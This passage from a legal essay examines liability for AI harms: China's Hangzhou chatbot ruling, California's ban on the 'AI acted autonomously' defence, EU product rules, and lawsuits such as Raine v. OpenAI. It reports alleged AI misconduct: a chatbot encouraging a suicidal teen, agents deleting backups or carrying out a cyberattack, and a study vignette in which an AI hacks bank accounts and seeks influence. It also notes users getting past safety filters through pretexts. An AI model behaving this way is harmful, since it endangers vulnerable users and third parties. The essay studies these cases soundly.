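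The court required proof of fault for the false information. It classed the chatbot as a service, to which China's strict product liability doesn't apply. Its reasons included the lack of workable quality standards for such a service, the risk of holding back the industry, and the provider's limited ability to foresee and control what the model generates. The court held that the company had taken reasonable care by putting warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the interface, and by using common techniques to improve accuracy, such as having the model look up documents before answering. Liang also offered no evidence that he had missed an application or suffered any other loss. Neither side appealed.

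CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) reprints an analysis by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, which dates the decision to December 2025. According to the analysis, the court had not published the full judgment and would expect more of services in fields such as healthcare and counselling.

Both decisions start from the premise that a chatbot isn't a legal person, but Rivers concluded that the airline was responsible for what its chatbot said, while the Hangzhou court concluded that the chatbot's promise bound nobody. The facts explain much of the difference. Air Canada's chatbot was answering questions about Air Canada's own fares on the airline's site, where customers expect answers to come from the airline. The Chinese chatbot answered questions about everything, and no one would plausibly offer 100,000 yuan for a wrong answer.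 Liang was also in a much weaker position than Moffatt, who had two airline receipts.

The Hangzhou decision still gives some support to companies that point to their AI's autonomy. The court counted the provider's lack of foresight and control as a reason to require proof of fault, which Liang couldn't provide. But it never excused the provider on the ground that the AI did it.

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

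California's legislature set out to take the opposite approach to unpredictability. Its *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, in force since January 1, 2026.

Subdivision (a) defines artificial intelligence broadly, as any machine-based system, whatever its degree of autonomy, that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect the physical or virtual world. The Assembly's privacy committee took this to cover everything from search engines to the most advanced models. A plaintiff doesn't need to show that the system was especially autonomous.

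Under subdivision (b), anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system and is sued over harm it allegedly caused may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". Because the clause covers users, the technician in the backup case couldn't make that argument either. The clause doesn't create a new claim, so the architecture firm would still have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

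Subdivision (c) keeps other arguments available. Its first paragraph lets a defendant present "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". The wording is a little confused, since the defendant must prove an affirmative defence, while the plaintiff must normally prove causation and foreseeability. The second paragraph preserves evidence about "the comparative fault of any other person or entity". The statute doesn't define "entity", so a defendant might try to assign a share of fault to the agent itself, but a court that allowed this would in effect be allowing the banned argument. An agent-run company of the kind Delaware proposes would more easily count as an entity. Claims Journal (2026) describes that proposal as corporate personhood for autonomously run firms.

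Subdivision (c) wasn't in the original bill, and its absence caused most of the opposition. TechNet, a technology industry group, argued that the bill would eliminate arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error, and risk imposing strict liability for any harm linked to AI. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, objected that legislators were deciding what defendants couldn't argue before working out when plaintiffs could sue. The privacy committee replied that the bill left the basis of liability unchanged, and asked what recourse injured people would have if a defendant could blame the tool.

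By June 2025 the disagreement had narrowed. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce told the Senate committee that they understood the bill's aim but feared judges would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The committee answered that defendants could still rebut the plaintiff's case. The Senate then added this assurance to the bill, and the Children's Advocacy Institute credits that change with removing the opposition. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0.

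Supporters argued mainly from deterrence. The Institute pointed out that an AI system has no liability insurance or bank account, and compared its developer to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who can't shift the blame to the dog. The comparison implies stricter liability than the bill imposes, because California makes owners pay for dog bites even if they were careful, whereas a careful developer can still win under section 1714.46.

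Legislators had also hardly seen the defence they were banning. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the analysis for the final vote, calls the bill "largely preemptive" and notes that AI defendants had relied on other arguments, such as free speech and the federal immunity for online platforms. The law firm Baker Botts, however, writes that some developers have attempted the defence. No court appears to have published a decision applying the section in its first eleven months.

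### Whether autonomy can return as unforeseeability

A storage company sued in California could make several arguments that resemble the banned one:

- "The agent picked that folder by itself, so we aren't responsible." Subdivision (b) bars this.
- "The drive had failed before the agent touched it." The company can argue this, because it disputes whether the agent caused the loss at all.
- "We tested thousands of deletions and built in a recovery period, and this one still got through." The company can offer this as evidence of reasonable care.
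- "The technician ignored our instructions to check the drive." Subdivision (c) allows this as evidence of comparative fault.
- "No reasonable company would have expected this." Subdivision (c) allows this too, and it's where the autonomy defence could come back.

In its final analysis, the Assembly describes the claim that an AI system "acted unforeseeably" as one the bill is meant to rule out, but that sentence describes a version of the bill that didn't pass. The privacy committee quoted the same sentence in May, from an earlier analysis, months before the Senate protected foreseeability evidence. A judge would probably follow the enacted text.

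Causation is a harder question. A defendant that calls the agent's choice an intervening cause is making the autonomy defence in legal terms. The Assembly's analysts wrote that the bill would stop defendants from calling an AI system's conduct an "independent cause", yet its text lets them present evidence on causation. One way to reconcile the two is to let a defendant argue that nobody could have expected this kind of harm, while giving no weight to the fact that a machine chose it. O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025) also interprets the law as letting a defendant show that its own actions didn't cause the harm. Jurors might find it hard to separate the argument that the harm was unforeseeable from the argument that the machine chose it, because the same engineer would give the same evidence for both.

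A company that argues it couldn't have foreseen the harm, rather than only that the AI acted autonomously, invites questions about its test results, incident reports and internal messages. The more it stresses that the model is unpredictable, the easier it is to ask why it gave the model permission to delete files. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, makes a similar argument. It alleges that a cyberattack by the company's agents was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper oversight. OpenAI's liability is undecided.

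So a company can raise the argument again, but it would fail in the backup case, where the harm is the obvious one for a cleaning tool. The argument would work better for a developer further from the harm. If a hobbyist adapted a freely available language model to control a greenhouse, and it killed the plants, the model's developer could plausibly say it had no reason to expect that kind of damage. The developer should probably win, for reasons unrelated to the system's independence.

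On September 7, 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance that makes proof of fault the general rule for AI harms. Under the guidance, AI itself bears no responsibility. According to Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, judges deciding whether a defendant was at fault should consider the system's autonomy and the parties' ability to foresee and control the risk. A defendant in China can therefore cite the system's autonomy to argue that they were less at fault, while a defendant in California has to argue about foreseeability and rely on the jury to connect it to autonomy.

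### The European Union's product rules

The European Union has made a company's foresight much less important. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 law and imposes strict liability for products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A victim must prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them.

The directive counts software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online by subscription, which is the opposite of the Hangzhou court's classification. It also treats AI developers as manufacturers. But it excludes information as such, and free open-source software that isn't supplied commercially. Individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Liang would probably have lost in Europe too, because wrong advice about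 a university causes purely financial loss, which the directive doesn't cover.

Suppose the storage agent had erased a family's photographs. The family could claim the cost of recovering them, but would struggle to prove how a neural network chose the folder. Under the directive, if the family presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company refuses. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically follows from it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these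 presumptions.

The directive's provisions on learning read almost like an answer to Matthias. In judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the rules, adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. If a passenger were hurt, Matthias's elevator company could no longer use the elevator's own adjustments as a defence, though the executive would still get no compensation for the missed meeting.

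A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product, but not if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. If the family subscribed in January and a new model version in March made the agent reckless, the company couldn't escape liability by pointing to the January version's good record.

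A manufacturer still has a defence similar to the autonomy defence. It can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The test is what anyone could have known, so a company's own ignorance isn't enough. A developer would struggle to show that nobody could have discovered that agents sometimes delete the wrong files.

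In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases outside product liability. It would have made it easier to prove that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A business such as the architecture firm, which the product rules don't protect, therefore has to rely on contract and each country's ordinary law of fault.

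The United Kingdom has passed neither law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consulted on its statement about AI harms in early 2026, but the statement only interprets existing English law, so it gives claimants no presumptions and no new right to compensation.

### Deterred innovation and liability without fault

Companies and some courts object that liability will discourage useful AI. Chamber of Progress warned California that the bill would chill investment and cited the industry's $20 billion in annual taxes, though that figure doesn't indicate how the industry would respond to lawsuits. A Hangzhou judge commenting on the chatbot case feared a "chilling effect" if courts imposed heavy liability on a young technology.

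The worry is most persuasive where a product does a lot of good that its maker can't charge for. A cheap diagnostic tool might save many lives in poor districts and earn very little, while a handful of wrong diagnoses could bankrupt the company. Under full liability, the company might never sell the tool. But leaving misdiagnosed patients without compensation would be a harsh solution. The United States faced a similar problem with childhood vaccines, and in 1986 Congress created a program that pays injured people from a tax on each dose and largely protects manufacturers from lawsuits. Legislators could do the same for particular kinds of AI.

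For most commercial products, the Senate committee's reply seems adequate. Companies that face liability invest in testing and monitoring, which they would have less reason to do if they had immunity. Some American senators want to go further. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push to make the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable, to give them more incentive to prevent harm.

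The other objection is that it's unfair to make a company pay when it did nothing wrong. Wu argues in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* that calling an activity "high-risk" isn't enough to justify strict liability, and that a fault rule lets courts properly examine how each party behaved. Supporters of strict liability can answer that ordering a company to pay doesn't accuse it of wrongdoing. Somebody must bear the loss, and although the architecture firm kept only one backup, it did nothing else to deserve the loss either.

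Steven Shavell also gave an economic reply in a 1980 article comparing strict liability with negligence. He pointed out that a negligence rule gives a company no reason to consider how much of a risky activity it does. As long as each deletion meets the standard of care, the storage business can run a million of them, and victims bear the losses from the accidents that still happen. Under strict liability the business has to pay for those accidents, so it may decide that some drives aren't worth cleaning automatically. Victims who know they will be compensated may take less care, which is a good reason to keep comparative fault.

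## The view that the user is to blame for misuse

Suppose instead that the architecture firm fires its bookkeeper and forgets to change the password to the cloud drive. That evening he picks out the folder of drawings by name, tells the storage agent to delete it, and clicks past a warning that deletion is permanent. The storage company could still spread the loss among its subscribers, but most people would want the bookkeeper to pay, because he was wrong to ask for the deletion and the product did what he asked.

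Companies appeal to the same intuition when they raise the misuse defence, which California's AB 316 still allows. This defence is almost the opposite of the autonomy defence, because the complaint is that the system followed its user too closely. But the cases that have reached the courts are harder than the bookkeeper's. In several, the user was young or ill, and in some the user was also the person who died.

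### Why the user might be responsible

Nobody can prevent every misuse of a general-purpose tool. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If one in a million of them got past the safeguards and came to serious harm, that would be more than 900 people a week. Stricter safeguards also make a chatbot less useful to other users. For example, a chatbot that refuses to discuss poison can't help a parent whose toddler has just swallowed some.

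A company can't supervise every conversation, and most users wouldn't want it to, so it publishes terms of use that set out what the product isn't for. Someone who agrees to the terms and then breaks them has used the product in a way the company never offered. It seems unfair to make the company pay for the result, and to make everybody else pay through its prices.

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré also argued that when a person acts freely, deliberately and with full information, someone who merely gave them the opportunity usually isn't responsible for the result. For example, a shopkeeper who sells matches to an arsonist hasn't caused the fire. Courts have traditionally reasoned about suicide in a similar way. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court refused to hold church counsellors liable for the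 suicide of a young man they had been advising, because counsellors who aren't therapists had no legal duty to prevent it.

The causation argument is weakest when the user's act wasn't really free, as with a child in a mental health crisis. It also fails when the reason for taking care is to prevent that kind of deliberate act. A locksmith who gives a stranger the key to a customer's flat can't put the whole blame on the burglar, because locksmiths are supposed to be careful with keys to prevent burglary.

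### Two tests for a defective design

American courts judge a product by whether it had a design defect, and a user's carelessness or even dishonesty doesn't settle that question. California's rules for design defects come from a case about an accident at a building site.

Ray Barker was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader when its load of lumber began to shift on sloping ground. He jumped clear and some of the lumber hit him. The trial judge told the jury to consider whether the loader was unreasonably dangerous for its *intended* use, and Barker lost. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) the California Supreme Court overturned that result, because a maker must also think about uses it didn't intend but could reasonably foresee. The court gave injured people two ways to prove a design defect:

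- **Consumer expectations.** The product failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when someone used it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.
- **Risk-benefit**, which lawyers elsewhere call risk-utility. The injured person shows that the design caused the injury. The maker then has to prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its dangers. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for users.

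In a 1994 case against General Motors, the same court limited the consumer-expectations test to products that jurors can judge from everyday experience. If jurors would need an engineer to explain the trade-offs, they must use the risk-benefit test.

Section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) is less favorable to victims. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The victim normally has to prove that the alternative existed, and consumer expectations are only one consideration. The burden of proof therefore depends on which state's law applies. In California, the storage company would have to justify selling an agent that never asks for confirmation. In a state that follows the Restatement, the architecture firm would have to show that a confirmation prompt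 was a reasonable alternative, which it could easily do in this case.

### Misuse that a maker should expect

People stand on chairs to change light bulbs, and a chair that collapses under them may well be defective even though chairs are for sitting on. Under California's standard jury instruction on product misuse (number 1245), the company must prove that the user misused the product in a way "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable", and that the misuse should be considered the sole cause of the harm. This defense can fail even when the use was forbidden, stupid or criminal, because such uses can still be foreseeable.

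The bookkeeper's revenge probably wouldn't count as extraordinary misuse, because sacked employees who destroy files are a familiar problem. The storage company should still win. Its agent gave a clear warning, and it's hard to imagine a sensible design that stops someone with the right password from deliberately deleting a file. A company that fails to prove extraordinary misuse loses that defense, but the jury still has to find something wrong with the design.

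Misuse can also reduce a company's liability without eliminating it. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), the California Supreme Court extended comparative fault to strict product liability, so even a company that is liable for a defective product can ask jurors to assign part of the fault to the user.

### What the Raines and OpenAI allege

The leading test of this view is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. On August 26 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* includes claims of strict liability and negligence over ChatGPT's design and its lack of adequate warnings.

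Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*, reported in October that the family had gone further and accused OpenAI of removing protections. In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that from July 2022 OpenAI's guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content. They say the company replaced those guidelines in May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, with a document called the Model Spec, which told the assistant not to "change or quit the conversation" when the subject was mental health. They also allege that in February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and moved them to a section on taking extra care.

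The family also says that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nobody stepped in. His use of ChatGPT grew from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, gave him instructions and offered to help him write a note.

OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company calling the death "a tragedy" that, on a full reading of the chats, "was not caused by ChatGPT". Its lawyers said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Carrier Management reports that, according to the filing, he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it and that people he trusted had not responded when he asked them for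 help.

According to PC Gamer, OpenAI attributed the harm, in whole or in part, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". The company pointed to its terms, which prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also claimed he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around the safety filters. OpenAI also invoked Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people publish on them.

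Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". When the family first sued, the New York Times reported that Adam had got the idea for his pretext from ChatGPT's replies. If the chats confirm this, it is hard to call the pretext misuse by Adam alone.

OpenAI says the family quoted the conversations selectively. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), it says it gave the court the transcripts under seal to supply the missing context. It added in December that the family wanted to keep only some of them sealed. Both accounts remain allegations until a jury sees the transcripts.

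### Whether a chatbot is a product

The strict liability claims fail if ChatGPT isn't a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms, ate poisonous ones, and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher wasn't strictly liable, because product liability law covers physical things and not the ideas in a book. A chatbot resembles a book in that most of what it provides is text, but nobody at OpenAI wrote or read the text that Adam saw, and features such as ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations have no equivalent in an encyclopedia.

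In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to role-playing chatbots on the app Character.AI. On May 21, 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She ruled that the app was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims, so far as they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas or expressions within it.

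The headline of *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) slightly overstates the decision. Conway said only that she wasn't prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, so the company could have raised the free speech argument again. She kept the company's two founders in the case, which Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that represented Garcia, considered especially notable. She also allowed claims against Google, based on allegations that it had significantly helped the company and knew of the dangers.

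The case didn't reach a jury. In January 2026 Garcia, Character Technologies and Google told the court that they had agreed to settle, along with families in several other states. They didn't publish the terms. Conway's decision may persuade other judges, but it doesn't bind a court in California.

A California judge had already taken a different view of apps in lawsuits by young people against social media companies. According to the *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike Third Party Misconduct* (2024), the court threw out the product liability claims in October 2023 but let the negligence claim proceed. If the judge in San Francisco did the same, the Raines could no longer use the *Barker* tests or make OpenAI justify its design. They would have to prove that the company was careless, which they are already trying to do with their allegations about its decisions.

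Section 230 could end the case earlier. A Mondaq overview for companies facing such claims describes a two-phase defence in which the company first argues that it is immune and then, if the claims survive, makes ordinary product liability arguments. But the statute covers information from "another" provider, and OpenAI's own model wrote the replies Adam received. The company's position would be stronger if it had displayed a message from another user.

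### Applying the tests to Adam Raine's death

If a jury treats ChatGPT as a product, the Raines can begin with consumer expectations. They argue that no ordinary consumer expects a chatbot to become a child's confidant and then help him plan his death, or its safety features to weaken with normal use. On the day they sued, OpenAI wrote that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". OpenAI can reply that language models are too technical for jurors to judge by everyday experience. That would be persuasive if jurors had to decide how the model works, but hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and jurors hardly need an engineer to tell them what a chatbot shouldn't do when a teenager is suicidal.

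Under the risk-benefit test, OpenAI would have to defend its design choices. The Raines say a safer design existed, because ChatGPT had once refused self-harm content and still refused to reproduce copyrighted books. They also accuse the company of poor testing, alleging that GPT-4o scored 100% on one self-harm category in single-message tests but 73.5% in longer conversations.

OpenAI has better answers here than its critics tend to acknowledge. The Raines quote a 2022 guideline on content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. That category is narrower than all conversation about suicide, so the later change may have been smaller than they suggest. The February 2025 document still instructed the model not to encourage or enable self-harm. A chatbot that ends the conversation when someone mentions suicide may also leave that person alone when they most need help. Altman, defending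 a later plan to relax some restrictions, wrote that the restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems".

The scale makes the trade-off worse. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million users, that is about 1.35 million people a week, too many for staff to review every conversation closely. But the company could choose something between reviewing them all and doing nothing. If a system had referred conversations to trained staff only when it was more than 90% confident, it would have referred Adam's 23 times. The Raines also cite clinicians who recommended that ChatGPT respond to any mention of suicidal thoughts by stating that it isn't human and directing the person to a helpline. A jury could find that design safer without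 accepting that silence is better.

Causation is probably the family's hardest problem. In California, they need to prove only that the defect was a substantial factor in Adam's death, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. But Adam had written that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, and OpenAI will argue that he would have died even without ChatGPT. ChatGPT's referrals to help also support OpenAI's case, although their value depends on what surrounded them. If ChatGPT named a helpline and then kept discussing the subject, as the family alleges, even a hundred referrals might show only that the system repeatedly detected the danger.

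The misuse defence would then require OpenAI to prove that Adam's use was highly extraordinary, which seems very difficult. The Model Spec of February 2025, two months before he died, listed providing self-harm instructions as an example of how the assistant might cause harm by following a user's requests. Having listed this danger, and later estimated how many people a week show signs of it, OpenAI can't easily call it unforeseeable. OpenAI could still ask the jury to assign some fault to Adam, but California holds a minor only to the care expected of someone of the same age and experience, and jurors may be reluctant to blame a 16-year-old in his condition at all.

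The terms of use do little to show that the user is to blame. A breach can support the argument that Adam used ChatGPT in an unintended way, but the *Barker* test covers foreseeable as well as intended uses. California courts have held since the 1960s that a seller can't use contract terms to escape strict liability for personal injury. Minors can also withdraw from most contracts they make.

No jury has heard any of this. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), issued on February 3, joined the Raines' case to eleven others against OpenAI, a move OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. Judge Stephen Murphy paused all twelve until a coordinating judge took over, which also delayed any ruling on whether the complaints were legally sound. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported in July that lawyers expected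 the number of suits to rise from about two dozen to 50 or more and that the litigation could take years. On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described families who were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

### When the user harms someone else

The case for blaming the user is stronger when the user commits a crime. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The widow of one victim sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the shooter and helped him plan the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

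OpenAI is making two points there. One is about knowledge, and the other is that even a company with some reason for concern may owe strangers nothing, since American law doesn't generally require anyone to protect one person from another. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. But a therapist is trained to judge threats and sees one patient at a time, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write about violence because they are working on a thriller or a history essay.

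Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow has also argued, in reply to OpenAI, that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct. She is trying to make the case about how OpenAI designed and ran a product, for much the same reason that Garcia did. The First Amendment argument would be much stronger against her if the case were about the words ChatGPT produced.

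In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a case about a shooting in a Walmart car park, Florida's Supreme Court held that a careless business could not reduce its share of the damages by assigning fault to the gunman. If that reasoning applied to OpenAI, blaming the shooter would either defeat the widow's claim completely or leave the company's damages unchanged.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reported that Florida's attorney general was also sending OpenAI a subpoena over the shooting. The state sued the company in June 2026.

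### X, Grok and illegal images

Elon Musk has blamed users more bluntly than OpenAI's lawyers have. In early January 2026, users of his social network X were asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Musk wrote on January 3 that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would suffer the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X's safety account repeated the warning.

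This view is partly right. Someone who asks for an illegal image of a real person has done something seriously wrong, and we don't need confusion or illness to explain it. But the comparison with uploading leaves out the company's role. An uploader already has the image, whereas Grok made these images and X then published them under its own chatbot's account.

Regulators focused on X's role. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on January 12 into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risk to people in the UK. California's attorney general began an inquiry two days later and soon sent a cease-and-desist letter. The European Commission opened proceedings on January 26 over whether X had assessed the risks before launching Grok's features in Europe. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot.

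British and European rules put duties on the platform, so X can't defend itself just by blaming the user who typed the request. A user can be guilty of making the image while X is in breach for making it so easy. In mid-January X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This made it hard to argue that a safer design wasn't feasible, since the company had produced one in about two weeks.

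### Whether a safeguard proves foresight

Engineers build a filter for suicidal messages because they expect people to send some. Every safeguard against a particular misuse is therefore evidence that somebody at the company foresaw it, and so is a ban in the terms of use. In the Raines' case, the flags on Adam's messages also suggest that OpenAI's systems had detected the danger in his own conversations.

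The argument is even more direct in seven lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. Families of people killed and injured filed the suits in San Francisco, accusing OpenAI of failing to tell the authorities after it flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI had banned the account in June 2025 but decided that the conversations didn't meet its threshold for contacting the police. The company therefore has to defend that threshold and can't simply repeat its argument from Florida that it could not have known.

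Companies can reasonably reply that expecting some users to misuse a system isn't the same as expecting a particular user to, and that most people whose messages trip a filter never hurt anyone. A safeguard is also evidence of care, which helps a company accused of negligence. And if lawyers can use every filter as proof of guilt, a cynical company might choose not to build filters or monitor its users.

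Companies might deliberately avoid learning about misuse to escape blame, but they would gain little because courts ask what a reasonable company would have expected. A chatbot company with no suicide filter, for example, would have to explain why it ignored a danger that all its competitors had noticed.

Evidence rules also limit the use of some improvements against a company that makes them after an accident. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, five months after Adam died. California doesn't let a plaintiff use a later fix like that to prove negligence, but its courts have allowed it in strict liability cases since a 1974 decision, *Ault v. International Harvester*. In the federal lawsuits over the two shootings, the rules exclude such evidence for both purposes, unless the company disputes a point such as whether the fix was feasible. These rules don't cover safeguards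 that existed before the harm.

A company can also get into trouble by advertising its safeguards. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main accusation is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. The states allege, among other things, that some of the guardrails are easy to get around. In that kind of case, OpenAI's account of how a 16-year-old repeatedly got past its filters would help the plaintiffs.

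## Whether calling an AI system autonomous changes whom people blame

A company that says its AI system acted on its own presumably hopes people will blame the company less, and a company that complains of misuse hopes they will blame the user more. Judges apply legal tests to these arguments, but jurors, customers and journalists also bring ordinary ideas about fault, which psychologists have studied. Most of their experiments use vignettes, which are short invented stories. Researchers vary some detail of the story, such as who decided to break the law, give each version to a different group, and compare how the groups rate the people and machines involved.

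### Blame as a judgement about control

Two psychological theories lie behind most of this work. Mark Alicke's culpable control model, from a 2000 article, holds that people blame someone according to how much control that person had over the harm. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, summarise the kinds of control that Alicke had in mind:

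- **Control over the behaviour.** Did the person act freely and on purpose, or by accident or under compulsion?
- **Causal control.** How much did the act contribute to the harm, and how close to it was the act?
- **Control over the outcome.** Did the person want the result and see it coming?

The technician in the backup case had control over the behaviour, because they typed the instruction freely. They had less causal control, because the agent's own step came between the instruction and the loss, and hardly any control over the outcome, because they didn't want or expect the drawings to disappear.

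Alicke also argued that people don't always reason in this order, and that someone who is already angry with a person tends to exaggerate how much control that person had. If he is right, a company's first public statement could affect blame beyond the facts it contains, because it may determine whom readers are angry with before they look at the evidence.

Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe describe a more orderly process in *A Theory of Blame* (2014), the path model that Nguyen and colleagues turned into questions for mock jurors. In this model, the questions about obligation and prevention apply only to unintentional harm. When people think the harm was intentional, they consider the person's reasons instead, and a good reason reduces the blame.

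On this theory, blame for an AI system's error depends on whether the reader thinks the system has intentions. A reader who thinks the storage agent deleted the folder on purpose will look at its reasons, and "nobody had opened it for eleven months" is a bad reason for destroying a backup. A reader who thinks that programs have no intentions will ask who had an obligation to prevent the loss, and will settle on the technician or the deployer, because a program has no obligations. Calling the deletion the agent's "decision" could therefore change whom readers blame, since it invites them to treat the agent as something that has reasons.

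People may also be tempted to blame a program because, as Joo (2024) points out in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, accusing an AI doesn't carry the social risk of wrongly accusing a person.

### When the AI chooses the means

Carro and Lagnado ran the most direct tests of whether an AI system's autonomy affects whom people blame. They recruited British and American participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and gave them a story in which a man called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system hacks into hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars.

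Participants rated Brown and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how much each had caused the loss, how much blame each deserved, and how well each could have foreseen it. They also estimated how likely the loss would have been without each one. In the first study, with 50 people, the AI scored 78 for blame and Brown 45. When explaining their ratings in their own words, participants mentioned intention or foresight in 26% of the explanations, autonomy in 20%, and rule-breaking in 18%.

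In the second study, about 160 people each read one of three versions. In one, Brown tells the AI to get the money by breaking into accounts at the bank. Another repeats the original story, in which he asks for money and the AI picks the method. In the last, Brown only mentions that he needs funds for a political campaign, and the AI concludes that money would increase its own influence and starts hacking. A third study swapped the roles for another 160 people, so that an AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. These are the average scores:

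| Version of the story | Cause: person | Cause: AI | Blame: person | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person orders the hack, AI carries it out | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Person asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hack, person carries it out | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, person chooses to hack | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

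People put most of the blame on the user if he ordered the hack, and on the AI if it chose the hack itself. An AI that also invented its own goal and pursued power scored almost exactly the same as one that had merely picked a bad way of making money. People seem to have cared whether Brown specified the harmful step, and very little about how independent the AI was beyond that.

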